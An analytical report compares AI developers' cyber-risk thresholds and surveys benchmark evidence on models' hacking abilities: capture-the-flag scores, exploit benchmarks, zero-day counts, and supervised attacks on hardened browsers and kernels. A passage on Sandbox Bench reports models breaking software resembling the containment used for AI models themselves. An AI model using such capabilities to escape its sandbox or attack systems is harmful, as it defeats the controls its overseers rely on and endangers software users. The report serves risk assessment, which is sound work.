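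Meta then rates how much the model contributes to a threat scenario. If the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of Meta's scenarios, the risk is critical and Meta stops development. If the model gives significant uplift without making the scenario possible, the risk is high and Meta doesn't release the model. This approach focuses on damage, but the word "uniquely" makes the critical level hard to establish. Once two developers have equally skilled models, each could argue that its own enables nothing unique. OpenAI says Meta's framework influenced its choice of which dangers to track, though it didn't adopt Meta's way of setting levels.

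Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, specifies the attacker. Its threshold is material uplift to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security, in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. An uplift study could test this fairly directly. It would probably miss a model that helps only elite teams, because less skilled participants wouldn't know what to ask.

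### The words that decide cases

Most of these definitions depend on a few ordinary words, and the frameworks leave a lot of room in how to apply them.

OpenAI gives no number for "many". In *Path to Astra*, the expert-led evidence for the Critical verdict was one attack chain against a hardened browser and another against a hardened operating system. The company also reported benchmark results, including two zero-days the model found while working on other flaws. Two targets are weak evidence if "many" refers to products, but if it refers to machines, a single popular browser or operating system could be enough, since a flaw in it may affect millions of them. It is also unclear whether the targets count as "critical", because OpenAI mentions military and industrial systems when it explains the danger, and a browser is at most a way into those.

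OpenAI defines High in terms of "reasonably hardened" targets and Critical in terms of "hardened" ones, but it doesn't say which protections separate the two. Most people would consider a current browser hardened if its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it runs untrusted code, is on. But it is easier to attack than the same browser on a locked-down computer whose owner has disabled risky features and whose security team watches for odd behaviour.

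The phrase "without human intervention" may be less strict in practice than it sounds. Someone has to give the model a target, tools and a computer to work on, and nobody would count that as intervention. A hint about where the flaw lies surely would count. Cases such as restarting a stalled run or picking the best of ten attempts fall in between. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the Astra verdict refers to work done "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker than the formal condition because it allows a person to guide some steps. The formal condition also sets no limit on time or money, so a model that needs a month and $1 million per exploit could meet it as fully as one that needs an hour.

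Novelty matters only for the strategy condition. It is unclear whether a model that broke into a well-defended bank by skillfully combining known techniques would count as using a "novel" strategy. OpenAI originally gave new zero-days and new methods of command and control (the attacker's remote channel to infected machines) as examples of what novel operations might involve. On that reading, an attack that uses one new zero-day could qualify even if the rest is routine. Novelty is included because defenders can't prepare for methods they haven't seen, but a fast and tireless attacker using old methods may be just as hard to stop.

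Finally, "end-to-end" can describe an exploit or a whole operation. An exploit chain is end-to-end if it starts with a web page and finishes with control of the computer. An end-to-end operation against a company has to continue through the network to the attacker's goal. Evidence of an end-to-end exploit chain supports the exploit condition but provides little evidence about the strategy condition, the condition that cyber ranges come closest to testing.

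### One borderline model under each definition

A model might work alone for 40 hours, find an unknown flaw in a popular browser with its usual protections on, and build a working exploit. The same model might fail against the best-defended targets, such as phones in their most restrictive security mode and corporate networks with an alert security team. No developer has reported exactly this model, but a threshold should make clear how to classify one like it.

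| Definition | Likely classification | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | High | The browser is a high-value hardened target, but the model can't break all software |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High, with a case for Critical | Whether success against one browser can support a claim about "many" systems |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Below both levels on this evidence | An exploit alone doesn't automate attacks on organisations or let an amateur disrupt infrastructure |
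| Google DeepMind, early 2025 | Probably below the uplift level | The cost of the whole attack, including the stages after the exploit |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | Unclear, though an alert is plausible | How much harm attackers would add in practice |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to version 3.0 | No formal cyber level | The company's own judgement |
| Meta, 2025 | High or critical | Whether the exploit is reliable, and whether it arrives before a patch |
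| Amazon, 2025 | Over the threshold | Whether a moderately skilled person could get the same result from the model |

Google's tenfold rule applies to the cost of a whole attack, so a model can make one step much cheaper without meeting it. Suppose an attack costs $250,000, including $100,000 for a browser exploit. A model that cuts the cost of the exploit to $2,000 makes it 50 times cheaper, but the whole attack still costs $152,000, a saving of 39%. Even a free exploit would produce a tenfold reduction only if exploits had made up at least 90% of the cost. The rule usefully excludes models that speed up a minor step. But it could also exclude a model that removes the single step most attackers can't do at any price, because a calculation of average savings leaves out people who could never have bought the exploit.

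Changing the 40 hours to 4 or 400 would make no difference under OpenAI's definitions. It would matter a great deal under Meta's, where the model must act faster than the defenders, and it would change Google's estimates of cost and harm. OpenAI's definitions depend more on the range of targets the model can break. If the same model could also break two other browsers and three operating systems, there would be a strong case for rating it Critical under the 2025 text, even if it still failed against the best-defended targets. Those failures would have kept it at High under the 2023 text.

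Astra's published results suggest that OpenAI interprets "many" fairly loosely. The hypothetical model's results roughly match the browser half of the expert-led evidence in *Path to Astra*, so succeeding against one hardened operating system might move the model up a level. It would then be subject to requirements during development as well as at release.

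## Capture-the-flag scores, from school level to professional level

In 2024, GPT-4o solved about a fifth of OpenAI's high-school CTFs and almost none of the professional ones. By April 2026, the standard GPT-5.5 scored too high on the professional set for the test to distinguish it from a stronger model, so OpenAI didn't run the set on GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI rated its models' cyber capability below High for most of the period in which scores rose, and the first model it rated High had a CTF score no better than its predecessor's.

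### What a challenge tests

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions back to DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 1993. In a web challenge, the flag sits on a machine running vulnerable software, which the player must break into over the network. In a cryptography challenge, the player gets an encrypted flag and has to find the mistake in the encryption. Grading is easy because the flag is a string that is either right or wrong. Solving a hard challenge takes skill, because the player has to understand an unfamiliar program, guess where it is weak and write code that works.

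But a CTF is easier than a real attack in several ways. Someone built the challenge to be solved, so a player who has failed for five hours knows there is still something to find. A researcher looking at real software doesn't know this and has to judge which leads are worth another week. (This kind of judgement was GPT-5.5's main weakness when OpenAI set it to find flaws in real software.) The target is also small, perhaps one program and a few files, whereas a browser has millions of lines of code. Nobody is defending the target either, so the player can crash the service, guess a thousand passwords and start again. Doing that on a company's network could get an intruder thrown out.

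OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) similarly describes CTFs as tests of "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills". CTFs leave out phishing, staying hidden and adapting to an opponent. A few contests do have live opponents, such as Anthropic's example of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams defend vulnerable networks against attackers. But developers' CTF scores come from puzzle-based contests.

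A low score can also mislead. Many companies have unpatched servers and reused passwords, which are much easier to exploit than a professional-level challenge, so a model that fails those challenges could still damage these companies.

### OpenAI's scores

From o1 onward, OpenAI used a set of just over 100 public challenges, which its in-house expert sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. The model worked on a Linux machine with the usual hacking tools but could not browse the web, so that it couldn't look up the answers. The scores are pass@12.

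| Model | Challenge set | Score | Cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Original | 46% high-school, 13% collegiate, 13% professional | Low |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Original | 61%, 21%, 21% | Low |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | Original | 80%, 55%, 41% | Below High |
| o3, April 2025 | Original | 89%, 68%, 59% | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Harder | Similar to o3 | Below High |
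| GPT-5, August 2025 | Harder | 27% | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Harder | 76% | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Harder | OpenAI's best so far | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Harder | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Expanded | 83.7% | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Expanded | 88.1% | High, below Critical |

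OpenAI changed the challenge set between o3's 59% and GPT-5's 27%, so the drop doesn't mean that GPT-5 was worse. In July 2025 it rebuilt the set with more recent challenges, removed trivial ones, and found that models scored roughly 30–50% lower. It then tested GPT-5 and o3 on the new set and found them about equal, with o3 slightly ahead on professional challenges. If the 27% is for professional challenges, as OpenAI's later figures are, o3 must have scored somewhere near 27% on the new set.

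OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) presents the 27% and the 76% as one trend, and that comparison is fairer. The last two scores in the table, 83.7% and 88.1%, don't continue that trend. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), they come from an expansion of the hardest CTFs "with additional hard challenges". Treating them as a continuation of the 76% would probably underestimate the progress between November and April.

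Pass@12 is also a generous measure, and OpenAI may have made it more so. The company ran each challenge 16 times and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", an ambiguous phrase. Under the standard formula, a challenge solved in one run out of 16 counts for 75% of a point, because a random choice of 12 runs would include the successful one 75% of the time. If OpenAI instead picked the 12 most favourable runs, the challenge counts for a full point and the measure is in effect pass@16. The difference matters most for challenges the model rarely solves.

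### Why the scores rose

Developers could show why scores rose by changing one thing about a model and rerunning the test, but they rarely publish such experiments. The jump in scores from GPT-4o to o1 coincided with reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* credits this training with large benefits in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect on hacking. OpenAI is more specific about o3 and o4-mini, attributing their gains over earlier reasoning models to better use of tools and an ability to benefit from long runs.

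There is better evidence about the cause of the jump from 27% to 76%. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows through compaction, which lets the model continue coherently when its window fills up. This is useful in hacking because the tools produce long logs and much of the work is trying one path after another. OpenAI allowed the model up to ten context windows. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company also links its models' recent gains to their working longer on their own.

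Irregular, the outside testing firm, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction and found no improvement. The model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium and 1 hard. Irregular and OpenAI used different challenges, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the jump came from the model's new ability to keep working and little from greater knowledge of hacking. Someone who tested the model with an ordinary setup in November 2025 could have found no progress since August.

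Irregular's later results fit this explanation. It gave GPT-5 only 50 turns per challenge but gave GPT-5.4 up to 1,000, with compaction, according to OpenAI. The table gives average success rates on Irregular's short challenges, which each test one kind of skill.

| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29% | 29% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 35% | 51% |
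| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% |

Scores in the evasion column, which covers avoiding detection, barely changed in a year. Irregular changed some of its challenges over that time, and a harder mix could hide some improvement. Ordinary CTFs don't reward evasion because they don't penalize noisy attacks, so a developer who followed only CTF scores would have seen rapid progress and missed that evasion seemed not to be improving. Irregular named weak operational security, the failure to avoid being noticed or identified, as a limit on what GPT-5.5 could do in the real world.

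### Cybench and Anthropic's results

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's tests because the company hasn't released them. *Cybench* (2024), from researchers at Stanford, was meant to be a test that anyone could run. It has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. For each task, the model gets a description, some starter files and a machine where it can run commands.

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. When the benchmark came out, models working without hints solved only tasks that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less. These times are more informative than labels like "professional", which depend on the judgement of whoever sorts the challenges. But they come from the fastest teams in specialist competitions, so an ordinary security engineer might need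 several hours for an 11-minute task.

Anthropic has tested most of its recent models on Cybench. With ten attempts per task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9% of tasks in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% that September. Sonnet 4.5 also beat Opus 4, released in May, and scored higher with one attempt than Opus 4.1, an update of Opus 4, with ten. Claude Opus 4.6 solved roughly 100% in February 2026, but with 30 attempts. In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran.

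The number of attempts therefore changed, and so did the set of tasks. Anthropic used 37 of the 40 tasks for Sonnet 4.5, dropping three that were difficult to set up, and 35 for Mythos Preview. The missing tasks make little difference, because Mythos Preview would have scored 87.5% on the full benchmark even if it had failed all five. I would worry more about memorisation if the result were close. The tasks are public and people post solutions to competition challenges online, so the training data of a model trained in 2025 may include some of those solutions. That could inflate the later scores, but it can't easily explain why the same models also improved on private tests.

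Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in this period, so none of these scores could have changed a verdict as they could at OpenAI. The company limited access to Mythos Preview mainly because of what the model did to real software.

### Google's challenge set

Google reports results on its own set of challenges and looks more closely at models that reach its alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that threshold for cyber uplift in 2025, and after a closer look Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the set, but it solved none of the 13 challenges in the second version from start to finish. Google again concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

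The two results for Gemini 3 Pro, 92% and 0%, show how much a CTF percentage depends on who chose the challenges. Neither result is wrong, but Google's staff learn more from the second set about what the model can't do, which they need to know when deciding whether it is close to a critical level.

### Small sets and repeated attempts

AISI's CTF suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The advanced ones include attacks on memory flaws and unpacking malware that its makers have disguised. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives the results on the expert level with margins of error:

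| Model | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |

The margins are wide because the expert level has few tasks. The five-attempt figures and their margins are consistent with a total of 21 tasks, which would mean that GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. A four-task difference is weak evidence for ranking one model above the other. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) correctly reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos Preview on these tasks, but AISI considered the lead within the margin of error.

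If GPT-5.4 had the same 52.4% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 98% of them within five independent attempts. It solved 71.4%, so there were probably several tasks it couldn't solve however often it tried. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 99.6%, and the actual figure was 90.5%. The newer model seems to have fewer tasks that it can't solve at all, which matters more to an attacker willing to keep trying than a higher success rate on tasks the older model could already solve.

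### Models against human competitors

In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's set of capture-the-flag challenges. That November, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, reported that it had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest competitions, ahead of 93% of the humans. It placed just behind the team ranked third in the world and just ahead of the team ranked seventh.

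Both results can be true because a rank depends on how the other entrants did. In a very hard competition, a team can solve well under half the challenges and still finish near the top. The researchers also built their own setup for the model. Many people enter competitions to learn, so beating 93% of entrants isn't the same as beating 93% of professionals. But the result shows that 27% on a hard set was a much stronger performance than it looks, and OpenAI's card included no human score for comparison.

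By 2026 this comparison was harder to make because the human competitors were using AI too. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a competitor who had come fifth playing alone the year before estimated that the same effort without a language model would now have earned about 75th place. The competitor used a virtual machine with standard hacking tools and ran Anthropic's coding agent separately on each challenge, on a plan costing $100 a month. Anyone with a subscription could therefore perform strongly in CTFs without a laboratory's scaffold, at least on challenges that the model did not refuse.

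### How the scores affected the verdicts

In April 2025 OpenAI gave two reasons for its verdict on o3. The model hadn't been able to "sufficiently succeed" at professional CTF challenges, and it couldn't get through OpenAI's simulated networks without being given solution code. Its CTF score of 59% was evidently too low, but OpenAI didn't publish the score that would have been high enough. OpenAI replaced the challenge set three months later, again without publishing a threshold. The new set was probably a better test, but scores on it were lower, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lowered the threshold to match or whether a model now had to be much stronger to reach it.

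OpenAI found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 76%, was still below its CTF threshold. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex passed the threshold with a score that matched GPT-5.2-Codex's. Unless OpenAI moved the threshold in between, it must be above 76%, and GPT-5.2-Codex must have been at or very near it in December 2025. OpenAI still kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) attributes this to a lack of consistency, which OpenAI measured with a different benchmark.

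Under OpenAI's rule from November 2025, excelling on CTFs, on that consistency benchmark and on its cyber range was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a poor CTF score alone could keep a model below High. Because CTFs leave out so much, this is a reasonable way to decide whether a model definitely has High capability. It is a less reasonable way to decide when to add safeguards, because a model could be very useful to attackers while still failing one of the three tests.

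Irregular's judgements changed more gradually. It concluded that o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would each give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. GPT-5.5 solved all of Irregular's short challenges, and Irregular found that it offered significant uplift to novices and moderately skilled attackers in work such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and some help to experts.

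## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

In November 2024, Google reported that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its Project Zero and DeepMind teams, had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine that runs inside most phones and browsers. The maintainers fixed it before it reached an official release. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Finding these zero-days (previously unknown flaws) is better evidence about real attacks than a capture-the-flag (CTF) score, because nobody planted them for a solver to find.

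A flaw alone doesn't give an attacker access to a system. Reports of AI "hacking" often mix up four tasks that models learned at different speeds.

| Task | What the model has to do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw | Trigger a flaw that someone else has described | CyberGym |
| Find an unknown flaw | Search software for a flaw nobody has reported | Counts of zero-days in real products |
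| Exploit a flaw | Turn it into code that takes control of the program | Firefox 147 test, ExploitBench, ExploitGym |
| Chain exploits | Combine flaws to get through all the layers of a hardened target | OpenAI's expert-led tests, FrontierCyber |

The last ability to appear was chaining exploits into a complete attack. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest cyber model, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack two months later.

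### Reproducing a known flaw

The main test of reproducing known flaws is CyberGym, which contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities in open-source programs. The model reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the program. The attempt counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version, which helps confirm that the model triggered the right flaw. Software maintainers reproduce flaws when they check bug reports, and attackers do so before they build an exploit.

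According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Mythos Preview solved 83% of the tasks in April 2026, with one attempt at each. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 51% and Opus 4.6 67%. The gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was probably smaller than 16 points. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, puts Opus 4.6 at 74%, following a note in a later Anthropic system card. The gain would then be 9 points.

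By June, the leading models had almost equal scores on CyberGym. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted security professionals, scored 85.6%, against 81.8% for the standard GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over Mythos 5 is 1.8 points, or about 27 tasks, which means very little. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make it very clear that the model must trigger only the flaw described. If any crash counted, frontier models would succeed on more than 95% of tasks.

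### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Many crashes are useless to an attacker. An exploit has to turn the malfunction into control over what the program does, and modern software has protections to prevent that.

Anthropic's Firefox 147 test grew out of its work with Mozilla, the browser's developer. The model received 50 categories of crash in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, and tried to build an exploit that ran its own code. Anthropic ran five trials per category, 250 in all. A trial earned full credit for running code, half credit for partial progress such as a crash the model could control, and nothing otherwise. *Section 3* gives the share of trials with at least partial success, and repeats the comparison without the two bugs that models exploited most:

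| Model | All crashes | Without the top two bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% (72.4% ran code) | 85.2% (4.4% ran code) |

Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 on both versions. It used four different bugs to run code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The 72.4% does not mean that Mythos Preview could exploit most Firefox flaws, because nearly every successful run ended up using one of the same two bugs. Once Mozilla had fixed those two, the model would have run its own code in about one trial in 23.

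However, an attacker needs only one good bug, and picking the most promising of 50 crashes is a large part of the job. Sonnet 4.6 may have been able to identify the best bugs but not exploit them. Its score rose when the two best bugs were removed, and the suggested explanation is that it had been trying and failing to exploit them while neglecting easier successes elsewhere. The test also covered only the JavaScript engine, and an attack on the whole browser would need a way out of the sandbox.

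ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures progress in smaller steps. Each flaw has 16 milestones, called capability flags, ranging from reaching the flawed code to running the attacker's code. OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw, counts the different milestones it reaches across all five, and divides by 16. If any attempt runs the attacker's code, the model gets full credit for that flaw. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws.

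This best-of-five rule can make an unreliable model look strong. If a model has a 20% chance of running its own code in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of earning full credit on a flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Partial credit on the remaining flaws would raise its score further. A model that succeeded in only 56% of single attempts on every flaw would still have an even chance of earning full credit on all 41. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but the score doesn't show how often a single attempt fails. It also doesn't show that Astra can exploit every flaw in the set, because in at least one task the model took control through a different flaw that it remembered.

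Partial credit also lets models with very different abilities get the same score. A model that reaches 12 of the 16 milestones on every flaw but never runs its own code scores 75%. A model that runs its own code in 24% of attempts and reaches no milestones in the rest would also average about 75%, but only this second model gives an attacker a working exploit. When Epoch AI uses ExploitBench, it averages over single attempts, which removes the best-of-five effect but keeps the partial credit.

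Old flaws may have appeared in Astra's training data, so OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and treats the gap between that score and 100% as a sign that the original test is exhausted. That is probably right, but the gap may overstate the effect, because OpenAI describes the newer result in terms of how often the model ran code, and partial credit may not count towards the 39.0%.

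ExploitGym gives no partial credit. Of its 869 challenges, 502 involve ordinary programs written in C or C++, 181 involve Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 186 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to work out how to reproduce the flaw. It must then attack a remote copy of the program and retrieve a newly generated secret string. A separate AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

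| Model | ExploitGym result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first published results | 120 of 898 (13%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first published results | 157 of 898 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026 | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | 48.5% |

These results don't form a single trend. The benchmark originally had 898 tasks, and OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version that keeps the model offline and prevents it from installing extra software. A similar change probably explains why GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than its predecessor. The gain from 32.1% to 48.5% is a better guide to progress because OpenAI published those two figures side by side.

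The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is also well below 100%. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the original flaws let an attacker run code at all, even in the default setting, where standard protections are off. If the same holds for the later version, GPT-6 Cyber solved roughly three-quarters of the solvable tasks. Models still succeeded on some tasks when the testers turned on widely used protections.

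OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber on a much larger collection of Linux flaws. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model, a version of Astra, as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. It reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same research harness. The new exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI may have spent different amounts on the two models despite using the same harness, but if the budgets were at all similar, a more than fivefold increase in four months would be hard to explain by spending alone.

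Epoch AI tried to measure the speed of these changes by combining about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was only 2–3 months ahead. Epoch also cites Anthropic's tests on real software, in which earlier models could rarely build exploits that ran their own code and Mythos Preview often could, even with little information about the flaw. Epoch's conclusion that Mythos Preview was a clear jump in exploitation is well supported.

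### Finding flaws that nobody has reported

Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery much less clear. It counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations, including users of Mythos Preview. In April 2026, when the model was released, the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262% above. Publication often lags behind discovery, so the rise in discoveries may have been larger.

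But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. A company that spends ten times as much on searching will probably find more flaws even with last year's model, so a higher count could come from a better model, more searching, or both.

Some of the partners' accounts suggest that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at finding flaws. Mozilla judged it as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. That figure covers OpenAI's models too, so it is weak evidence for an advance specific to Mythos Preview.

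The case of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggests the opposite. Its maintainers had used several AI scanners on the code before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding issues than earlier tools. Epoch takes this to mean that earlier models were already very good at discovery. It could also mean that curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, had few flaws left for even a much better model to find.

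AISLE, a security startup, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This shows that weaker models could understand those flaws, but not that they would have found them, since recognising a flaw that someone has already located is much easier than searching a whole codebase for it.

Epoch's most persuasive finding about discovery is that Mythos Preview's results were easier to use than earlier models'. The model judged severity better and raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. This can save a lot of time. For example, if a person needs two hours to check each suspected flaw, checking takes 40 hours per real flaw when 5% are real, but only 2.5 hours when 80% are. Attackers with few skilled staff benefit in the same way. An advance in exploitation can therefore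 reduce the work of discovery even if the model is no better at noticing flaws.

Discovery is also hard to score. SEC-bench Pro, one of the tests OpenAI used for Astra, measures whether a model can find 183 confirmed vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The tester must then decide whether the model found the flaw in question or a different one. OpenAI found that the public grader often couldn't trace a crash to its cause accurately enough, which artificially limited scores. It added an AI agent to review the model's work and check whether fixing the relevant source files stopped the crash. A discovery benchmark needs this extra judgement for almost every answer, whereas on an exploit benchmark, running the attacker's code is already strong proof of success.

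Evidence published since Epoch's June 2026 review makes a real improvement in discovery more likely. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unreported high-severity flaws in Firefox and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than people had thought. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026) notes that earlier AI models had already checked the browser. Mozilla itself classified the 81 flaws as high severity and soon began issuing fixes, so the result doesn't depend only on OpenAI's judgement. According to Shao, GPT-6 Cyber also exploited 948 Linux flaws, 588 of which were previously unknown.

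As with the earlier counts, a longer search could account for some of the increase. Direct comparisons are better evidence. 凤凰网科技 reports that on a new test of finding flaws in web applications without access to their source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra found 32.0%. That is a useful but modest gain from specialised training.

Many companies never publish their source code, so an attacker has to reverse-engineer the program. SRE-Bench tests this skill on 262 compiled files from 19 programs written privately to keep them out of training data. A file counts as solved only if the model meets all six of its objectives, such as those involving malware or device firmware. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the files and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens. Reverse engineering used to protect closed software from many attackers because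 it was slow, skilled work, though it is a separate task from discovering flaws.

### Attacking a hardened target

Hardened software is built on the assumption that some of its parts will fail. An attacker who takes over a browser's JavaScript engine has to escape the sandbox before reaching the rest of the computer. The operating system then limits what the escaped code can do. An attacker may therefore need several flaws that work together, and the exploit for one mustn't crash the program before the next can run.

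Outside testers found that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, couldn't produce a new exploit against a properly configured sandbox with modern patches, according to *Section 3*. This first layer of protection weakened quickly after that. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of 22 targets and Astra broke ten. The targets resemble software that OpenAI uses to contain its models, and all but one of the vulnerabilities involved are zero-days.

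Astra broke four of the five runtimes, which execute programs, but only five of the 14 parsers, which read files, and one of the three proxies, which control outgoing network traffic. OpenAI stresses that in real use, further layers surround this software, including virtual machines. A success on Sandbox Bench therefore breaks only one layer, which is still valuable to an attacker who can get through the others.

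OpenAI's expert-led tests required Astra to get through more of the layers. The model received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the target, and common tools such as debuggers. It could use the web and direct up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the job. Human experts supervised it but gave it no ideas.

In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days and combine them into an exploit that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then determined that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official stable release. They asked the model to adapt the exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

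The second stage is more important because it answers the most obvious objection to the first. The experts helped a little by noticing the missing protections and setting a new goal, but they gave no hint about how to reach it. An attacker who wanted to break into the official browser would have given the model that goal from the start.

In the operating-system test, Astra found several zero-days in a hardened version of a kernel and used one to gain full privileges within 12 hours. This kind of attack starts with an ordinary account or code already running on the machine. A browser exploit could provide that starting point, so the two results together resemble an attack that begins with a web page and ends with control of the computer. But OpenAI tested the exploits separately and didn't name the products, so it isn't clear that both would work on the same machine.

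The hours are also a poor measure of how much work the tests took. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout the 41-hour browser test, they would have done about 2,600 agent-hours of work. OpenAI gives no success rate for either test, so the results show that the model can succeed, but not how often it would.

### How broad the capability is

Irregular tested Astra on a much wider range of targets. Its FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets a goal that Irregular can verify, such as running code on a server, but nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route. Some challenges require a new zero-day, while others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by the difficulty that the firm predicted:

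| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as a model released two months earlier. Its successful runs also cost about a third as much, assuming the same price per token. Both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so the predicted difficulties warrant some caution. Models may struggle with different challenges than human experts do.

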